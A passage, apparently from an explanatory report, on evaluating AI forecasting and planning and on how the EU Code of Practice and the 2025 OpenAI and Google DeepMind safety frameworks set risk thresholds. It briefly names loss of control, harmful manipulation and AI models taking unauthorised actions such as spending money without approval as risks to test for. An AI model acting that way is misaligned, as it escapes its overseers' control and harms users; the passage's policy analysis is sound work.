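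That remedy works only if the named action is the only way the forecast can affect the outcome. A forecaster could estimate the bank's risk with and without a government guarantee, but customers who read the estimate for "no guarantee" might still rush to withdraw their money. An evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping test forecasts sealed until the outcome is known. Publishing a randomly chosen half and keeping the rest sealed would also show how much the forecasts change events.

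### How rules treat these abilities

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists planning and forecasting as possible sources of risk but sets no threshold score for either. It singles out four risks for every developer who signs: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Developers largely set their own limits. *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that before they release a model, they must write a safety and security framework that covers what triggers an evaluation, the categories of risk and the planned safeguards. They have to consider whether better planning makes loss of control more likely, but can choose how to measure this.

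Two large developers published revised frameworks in 2025, and neither included a threshold for forecasting. The April revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. It listed long-range autonomy, the closest match to long-horizon planning, only as a subject for research, and it no longer tracked persuasion. The September revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

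A threshold based only on forecasting or planning ability would be hard to justify, because the same model is far more dangerous with a payment account and thousands of users than without them. A more useful rule would tie a model's access to its test results. For example, a developer might require a model whose time horizon exceeds a working day to pass a test for unauthorised actions before it can spend money without approval.
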